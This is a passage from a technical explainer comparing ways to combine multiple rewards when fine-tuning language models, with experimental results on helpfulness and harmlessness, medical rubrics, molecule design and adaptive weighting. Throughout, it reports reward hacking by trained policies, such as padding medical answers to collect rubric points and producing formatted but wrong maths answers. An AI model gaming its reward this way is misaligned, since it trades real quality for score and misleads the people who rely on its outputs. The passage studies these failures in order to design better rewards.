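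When rewards are summed, GRPO can give different combinations of them the same advantage. Suppose there are two pass/fail rewards and two responses, one of which passes neither check. The other response gets the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. Combining the rewards with AND distinguishes these cases, because the response is rewarded only if it passes both. But if it passes only one, both responses get zero reward and there is no training signal.

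The paper's remedy is GDPO, which normalises each reward before adding the results. The response that passes both checks now gets twice the advantage of the one that passes only one. In the tool-calling test, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 40.9% and 39.2% for a larger one. The gain was smaller in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), where separate normalisation gave an average accuracy of 72.5% and merging the rewards first gave 72.1%.

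For a logical formula, normalising first changes what the formula means. Suppose the developer normalises each log pᵢ and adds the results. Apart from a constant, the sum is

(1/sd₁) · log p₁ + … + (1/sdₙ) · log pₙ,

where sdᵢ is the standard deviation of log pᵢ in the group. This is the weighted product from earlier, with exponents 1/sdᵢ that depend on which responses happen to be in the group. The less the responses differ on a property, the larger its exponent.

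For example, one response scores 0.99 on A and 0.30 on B, and another scores 0.98 on A and 0.80 on B. Their products are 0.30 and 0.78, so the second is clearly better. If these two responses form the group, normalising each property before combining the scores makes them tie, because the tiny lead on A counts as much as the large lead on B.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalising each reward separately can reverse a ranking. In its example, four responses are nearly equal on a reward the policy has already mastered, with random differences of up to 0.05, and one of them is much better on a second reward. Normalisation turns the random differences into ±1.41 and the real lead into 1.73, and the better response drops to second place.

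Adding the rewards before normalising can also fail. In another of their examples, the mastered reward varies by 0.03, and only one of the four responses scores above zero on the new reward, with 0.04. Noise in the mastered reward cancels that lead, so a response that scores zero on the new reward ranks first. Multiplying the rewards would rank the right response first, because the other three would get zero.

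Their remedy is to give more weight to rewards that vary more relative to their mean. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* instead reduces the weight of a reward as its average approaches the maximum. Suppose a response is one standard deviation above the group mean on format and half a standard deviation below it on correctness. With equal weights, its total is positive. If the average format reward is 95% of the maximum and the average correctness reward is 40%, weights of 0.05 and 0.60 make the total −0.25, so training makes the response less likely. The log-product also reduces the influence of high scores, but it does so for each response, through the slope 1 − pᵢ.

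Normalising each reward before combining them also weakens a veto. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for dementia care, lists as a limitation of GDPO that it treats safety as one of five normalised rewards. High scores on the other four can make up for a safety failure. If every response in the group is equally unsafe, the safety reward has no effect, so the policy learns to favour whichever unsafe response scores best on the other rewards.

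A developer can avoid these problems by applying the formula to each response's own scores and normalising the result afterwards. Liu and colleagues do this for one condition when they train a maths model to keep its answers short. They give credit for length only if the answer is correct, and compute this credit before any normalisation. With GDPO, adding this condition raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Halving the weight on length had changed that share by only 0.6 points, so the condition prioritised correctness more effectively than a smaller weight did.

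### Good on both, or good on average

An AND on each response is a different goal from an AND on a policy's averages, as the following two policies show.

| Policy | Average on A | Average on B | Responses good on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good on A only half the time, on B only the other half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Good on both half the time, on neither the other half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

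The two policies have identical averages, but the first never gives a response that is good on both A and B. High averages guarantee some overlap. If a policy is good on A 95% of the time and on B 95% of the time, at least 90% of its responses are good on both. With ten properties at 95% each, the guarantee is only that at least 50% are good on all ten. To find out how often a policy satisfies an AND, a developer has to count the responses that satisfy it.

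A max-min objective applies AND to averages. It scores each policy by the lower of its averages on A and B, so both policies in the table get 0.5. A policy that is always good on one and never on the other gets 0.

No single reward can rank policies the way max-min does. The first policy in the table is equivalent to tossing a coin for each response to choose between the always-A and always-B policies. Its expected reward under any single reward is the average of theirs, so it can't beat both, but under max-min it scores 0.5 while each of them scores 0.

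The coin toss illustrates the limit from Skalse and Abate discussed under OR. Max-min avoids this limit only if the same property has the lowest average, or is tied for lowest, under every policy, in which case the other properties never matter. Skalse and Abate prove similar limits for maximising one average while keeping another above a threshold, which is the kind of constraint that Lagrange multipliers handle.

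The reward should rank all policies correctly because training rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward must also be usable for comparing imperfect policies. It is easier to find a reward that only makes a chosen policy optimal, as long as that policy always responds to a given situation in the same way.

The proof doesn't rule out applying AND to each response. The product p₁p₂ is a single reward, and its average is the probability that a response is good on both criteria, if the judgements are independent. The theorem doesn't cover this average because it isn't a function of the averages of p₁ and p₂, as the table shows.

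Sometimes the averages are the right target. For example, a developer may want a model to work equally well in English and Spanish. Applying AND to each response makes no sense here, because each prompt is in one language and no response could be good in both. The developer can instead use max-min over the two averages, with a training method that tracks them and gives more weight to whichever language is behind.

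## Testing the composite reward against a weighted sum

If combining scores with a logical AND works, a policy trained on the combined reward should produce more responses that are good on every property than a policy trained on a weighted sum of the same scores.

### Counting the responses that pass on everything

The most direct measure is the joint pass rate, the share of responses that reach the threshold on every property. Separate averages for each property don't determine this rate, and can be consistent with a very wide range of values. For example, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, format and length, once with fixed equal weights and once with weights that adapt during training. The table shows the average scores for both methods and the joint pass rates consistent with them, treating each score as a pass rate.

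| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Possible joint pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 26.1% to 37.5% |
| Adaptive | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 0.2% to 60.7% |

The averages don't show which policy gives more responses that pass all three criteria. The adaptive policy's share of such responses is probably well above its lower bound, because solutions that hit the length limit tend to fail on both format and length. Confirming this would require counting the responses that pass all three.

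The count also needs a baseline. If the threshold for each property is the base model's median score, half of the base model's responses pass each threshold. With two independent properties, 25% pass both, and fewer do if the properties conflict. With ten independent properties, 0.1% pass all ten.

The judge should be different from the one used in training, since the policy may have learned to exploit that one. It also helps to plot each response's score on one property against its score on the other. If the policy compensates for low scores on one property with very high scores on the other, the plot will show many such responses. If the AND works, the two scores should be closer together.

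### Helpful and harmless

Wang and colleagues ran this test in 2024 with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each example is a conversation with two possible final replies and a label for the one that people preferred. There are about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The researchers trained the reward models on half of each set and used the other half for fine-tuning. The reward models were versions of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters.

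The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model. They first trained it on the preferred replies from the helpfulness data, then fine-tuned it with PPO for 20,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty. The runs that combined both rewards used only helpfulness prompts, because earlier work at Anthropic had found a tension between the two goals and needed a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also tested best-of-k, with k up to 191.

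The experiment compared the log-sigmoid AND with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best result from helpfulness weights between 0.1 and 0.9. A response counted as a win if it scored above the base model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, which had not been used to train the policy, scored the responses.

The AND had a higher joint win rate than the weighted sum in both best-of-k and reinforcement learning, and its advantage held at every KL level. Wang and colleagues plot these results but don't give figures in the text. With best-of-k and at low KL, the policy is too close to the base model to exploit the reward models much, so they attribute the gain in these cases mainly to the AND. At high KL, the weighted sum's win rate fell as reward hacking set in, and the gap grew much wider.

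The score plots also support the AND. Wang and colleagues compared policies at about the same KL. Responses from the policy trained with the AND often had similar helpfulness and harmlessness scores, while under the weighted sum one score was often much higher than the other. The sum also made reward hacking worse. Training pushed the policy toward very high harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and the policy exploited the helpfulness model more to keep its helpfulness score up.

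Part of the benefit at high KL comes from the log-sigmoid transformation itself, not from combining rewards logically. When Wang and colleagues trained on one property at a time, policies trained on the transformed reward still beat those trained on the raw reward at every KL level, according to both T5-XXL and a PaLM 2 judge. The transformation also made two shortcuts less common. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores tended to format their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

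Neither half of the transformation helped on its own. Subtracting the reference value without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because the subtraction doesn't change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 on every prompt did worse than the raw reward. This ablation covered only helpfulness, so it doesn't show how much a poor reference would damage an AND of two properties.

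The tuning favoured the weighted sum, because Wang and colleagues chose its weight by its results on the evaluation but did not search as widely for the best reference values for the AND. The definition of a win favoured the AND. In the best-of-k runs, the reference values were the estimated base medians, so the AND reward was designed to raise the probability of the same event that the evaluation counts as a win.

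The reinforcement learning runs were also far from ordinary conditioning, where γ = 1. For the AND, γ ranged from about 0.014 to 0.11, so the target raises each response's joint probability of being good to a power between about 9 and 70.

The experiments cover only two properties, so they don't show how well the product works with many. The models were also small. T5-XXL learned from the same comparisons as the training reward models, so it may share some of their errors. Wang and colleagues did not compare the product with other forms of AND, such as the minimum.

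### Medical answers with higher scores and lower quality

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests training with long checklists. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, using rubrics that mostly had 20 to 30 criteria. They ran GRPO for 300 steps with three random seeds and no KL penalty. Doubao-mini was the judge during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the main judge for evaluation.

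The comparison used two scores from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation. These criteria resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The policy never trained on this second set.

With a weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

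Judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model. It won 66% of comparisons with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 94% with GPT-5.6-luna, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

The researchers argue that the policy learned to collect easy points. In a weighted sum, a correct decision about emergency care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, but the reminder is far easier to produce. They tested this explanation before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how each edit changed the reward. The table shows the changes in points on a 100-point scale. The middle column shows results for a reward that groups the original criteria and requires all the criteria in a group to hold. The last column shows results for ProRubric, the paper's full method.

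| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for naming an item, but it did not make the key advice more valuable. Deleting that advice lowered the score by less than a point with or without the groups, possibly because many answers already failed another criterion in the same group and had no credit left to lose.

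A developer can run this kind of test on any reward with just some judge calls. If an edit makes answers worse but raises the reward, training will probably make that change more common.

### How ProRubric groups the criteria

ProRubric divides each rubric into two to five groups, called dimensions, which follow the stages of a medical consultation. Let qᵢ be 1 if the response meets a wanted criterion or avoids an unwanted behaviour, and 0 otherwise. A dimension k gets credit only if all its criteria hold:

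sₖ = product of qᵢ over the criteria in dimension k.

Its weight Wₖ is the sum of the absolute weights of its criteria, and the reward is

R = (W₁s₁ + … + W_K s_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K).

This is a weighted sum of ANDs. If each criterion holds independently with probability pᵢ, the expected reward rises with pᵢ at the rate

(Wₖ / total weight) × product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the dimension.

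Suppose a dimension has four equally weighted criteria. If the other three each hold with probability 0.9, improving the fourth raises the composite reward 2.9 times as much as it raises the weighted sum. If they each hold with probability 0.3, it raises the composite reward about a ninth as much. The two increases are equal when the other three each hold with probability of about 0.63.

The formula therefore predicts that ProRubric will mainly push the policy to complete dimensions that are nearly complete. After training, the models completed dimensions that had been one criterion short more often than those that had been missing more criteria, but this was also true of models trained with the weighted sum.

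An AND covers only what the criteria mention, and most rubrics don't forbid burying the main advice or suggesting a needless test. ProRubric therefore adds a failure clause to each dimension, which works as a veto on that dimension. A language model writes the dimensions and clauses once, before training. The training judge reads each dimension and returns a single verdict. The system never computes the product because the AND is part of the judge's instructions.

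In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns 32 criteria with a total weight of 233 into four dimensions, which are recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency dimension fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation. But an answer that fails this dimension can still earn 75% of the reward from the other three, because dimensions can compensate for one another.

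### What the regrouping changed

The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
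| ProRubric with partial credit for each dimension | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Both also improved coverage, but every version stayed well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters because adding material for another dimension still earned points.

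The results are stronger evidence against the weighted sum than for a strict AND. ProRubric's all-or-nothing verdicts worked about as well as giving partial credit within each dimension or asking the judge for one overall score on the original checklist, so the researchers don't claim that a strict AND is the best operator. None of the better rewards is a sum of separately scored criteria. The version with a single dimension had lower coverage, probably because all the responses got the same reward in about two thirds of its GRPO groups.

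Other changes to the weighted sum did not help. Halving the maximum response length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight on formatting and duplicates gave an appropriateness score of 25.3. This suggests that better fixed weights would not have solved the problem.

A KL penalty made a larger difference with ProRubric than with the weighted sum. With a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. At 0.04, both policies stayed close to the untrained model and had the same coverage. The researchers had decided in advance that ProRubric should lead by at least five points on appropriateness at 0.04, but it led by only 4.3. It met their other target, a ten-point lead at 0.005.

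Two further results weaken the case for changing the formula. First, the researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. With an ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new criterion covers much of what the physicians' criteria measure, but it suggests that part of the problem was a missing requirement. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised its score to 43.1.

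Ordinary supervised training on a set of high-scoring example answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model and every reinforcement learning method. Its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. But it did worse in other subjects. With the 8-billion-parameter model, supervised training lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 12.0 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.1.

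The larger model showed the same pattern on medical answers. Appropriateness fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 with the weighted sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall score.

### How far the medical result depends on the judge

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote ProRubric's dimensions and also graded the trained models, which could have favoured the method. With the same seed, appropriateness was 38.1 when another model wrote the dimensions and 39.8 when DeepSeek wrote them. The version that grouped the original criteria did not rewrite them, but it still used DeepSeek's groups.

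GPT-5.6-luna also ranked the weighted sum last, but it put simple grouping ahead of ProRubric. It scored the untrained model 33.7, grouping 22.4, ProRubric 20.3 and the weighted sum 14.4. Without a rubric, the judges disagreed about whether ProRubric's training had helped. DeepSeek preferred ProRubric to the untrained model in about two thirds of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

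Physicians did not grade the trained models. On an existing set of graded answers, DeepSeek agreed with individual physicians slightly less (0.62) than physicians agreed with one another (0.65). Coverage and appropriateness are also weighted sums of criteria, so neither shows how many answers met every requirement.

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other domains, using four general criteria for appropriateness. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

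| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

On science tasks, grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of ProRubric's 7.5-point gain, so most of the gain also depended on rewriting the criteria. The science rubrics require things like a specific derivation, which the policy can't satisfy by naming a term. On writing tasks, the weighted sum itself improved appropriateness, and the researchers don't know why.

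The weighted sum also did slightly better on ResearchQA, scoring 62.9 against ProRubric's 61.1. This is consistent with how the two rewards work, since ResearchQA gives higher scores to long answers that cover many points. Across seven benchmarks, ProRubric averaged 46.9 and the weighted sum 45.6.

### Joint success in molecule design

The drug-molecule experiments of Gao and colleagues give the clearest counts of outputs that meet every requirement at once. A molecule succeeds only if it improves every weak property by a set margin and keeps every good property within a set range. Strict success requires every property to reach a fixed target level. The table shows results for a model based on Mistral-7B, averaged over five tasks with 500 test molecules each.

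| Training reward | Success | Strict success | Similarity to the original molecule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean of sigmoid scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
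| GDPO, smooth minimum of sigmoid scores | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse, while both AND-like rewards improved it. The sigmoid added another nine or ten points.

Gao and colleagues did not try an arithmetic mean of the sigmoid scores, which would have been a useful comparison. The properties have very different scales, with a required improvement of 1.0 for a measure of fat solubility but only 0.1 for general drug-likeness. If the arithmetic mean they did test used the raw values, reaching the first target would add ten times as much reward as reaching the second. Some of its failure may therefore come from the scales instead of from compensation.

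The evaluation also used the same property predictors as training, so it can't detect a policy that learned to exploit them. Each test allowed 20 candidates and counted as a success if any of them passed, so the figures overstate how often a single molecule meets every requirement.

### A steeper penalty below a threshold

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* takes its formula from economics, where an extra unit of a good is usually worth less to someone who already has plenty. For a score r and a threshold τ, the version that worked best is

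u = log(1 + r − τ) above the threshold, and u = 2(r − τ) below it.

Like the log-sigmoid transformation, this rewards gains on low scores more than gains on high ones, but it never flattens out completely. At 4.60 points above the threshold, its slope is still 0.18, compared with 0.01 for the log-sigmoid. Its value also isn't the log-probability of any event.

The researchers trained Gemma 2B on the same Anthropic data as Wang and colleagues. They transformed only the harmlessness score, with τ = 0 on every prompt, and added the raw helpfulness score. A judge model then compared the resulting policy with one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the first policy won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

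This reward still lets high helpfulness make up for low harmlessness, because it rises at a constant rate with helpfulness. If A is helpfulness and B is harmlessness, response X from the earlier example gets 2.20 + log 3.20 = 3.36, and Y gets 1.52. But a response with Y's scores swapped gets 4.60 − 0.40 = 4.20, so it ranks above X despite falling below the harmlessness threshold. Transforming both scores would rank X first.

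The judge compared helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another, so the two win rates can't show how many responses improved on both.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the steeper penalty. When the researchers kept the penalty but left scores above the threshold unchanged, the policy still beat the one trained on the plain sum, winning 65% of comparisons on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. When they only flattened the scores above the threshold, the policy won 88% on harmlessness but just 7% on helpfulness, because it started avoiding questions.

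The method was sensitive to its settings. In a separate search that transformed helpfulness instead, increasing the slope below the threshold from 1 to 3 raised the harmlessness win rate from 29% to 85% and lowered the helpfulness win rate from 61% to 28%. A fixed threshold may contribute to this sensitivity, since the same raw score can mean different things on different prompts. The researchers describe their fixed threshold as more principled and scalable than the prompt-specific references of Wang and colleagues, but don't test the two against each other.

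### Keeping the sum and adapting its weights

A developer can also keep the weighted sum and change its weights during training, as Yuan and colleagues do. In their maths experiment with equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 between steps 35 and 40, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three available points.

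Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), gives each reward a priority

Uᵢ = lag × volatility × stagnation,

and sets its weight in proportion to Uᵢ, so that the weights average 1. The lag is log(1 + exp(5(m − mᵢ))), where mᵢ is the recent average of reward i and m is the mean of these averages. The other two factors are larger when a reward varies a lot relative to its average and when it has stopped improving.

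Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 while format and length both average 1. Based on the lag alone, AMRP would give accuracy a weight of about 2.56 and the other two 0.22 each. A wrong answer that passes on format and length would then get 0.44 points, and a correct answer that fails on both would get 2.56. With equal weights of 1, the wrong answer would get 2 points and the correct answer 1.

On Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over three maths benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights and 60.7% with AMRP, the adaptive method. Accuracy reached only 45.9% when its reward had a fixed weight twice that of the others. AMRP did worse than equal weights on format and length. Its plain average over accuracy, format and length was therefore 66.8, compared with 75.4 for equal weights, so choosing a policy by that average would favour the less accurate one.

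Fixed weights did more harm with some training algorithms than with others. With PPO, equal weights gave an accuracy of 54.3%, close to the untrained model, and AMRP gave 57.8%. With GDPO, equal weights gave 52.5% and AMRP gave 57.2%. The large fall under GRPO is therefore not a fair estimate of a weighted sum's general effect.

AMRP also helped on questions that require citations. The average of correctness and citation quality rose from 51.0 to 59.1 for Qwen3-4B, and from 59.2 to 75.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. On open-ended prompts, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together, the gain was only about half a point for each model. A fixed weighted sum may be good enough in such cases, although this test scored responses with the same reward model used in training.

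AMRP has been tested with more kinds of reward and more training algorithms than the AND rewards in the other papers. The evidence for AND is stronger on joint success, because Wang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues counted responses that passed on every property, while Yuan and colleagues reported separate averages. None of the five papers directly compares a logical AND with adaptive weights. Wang and colleagues kept the sum's weights fixed within each run, and the reweighted rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was also fixed.

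The maths task would suit that comparison well. A product of the accuracy, format and length scores would give a well-formatted wrong answer zero from the first step, whereas AMRP changes the weights only after accuracy falls behind. But the product would also give zero to a correct answer in the wrong format. The untrained model got the format right only 26% of the time, so at most about a quarter of its responses could have passed on all three. In GRPO groups where none passed, the policy would learn nothing from the product, while AMRP could still give credit for each property separately.
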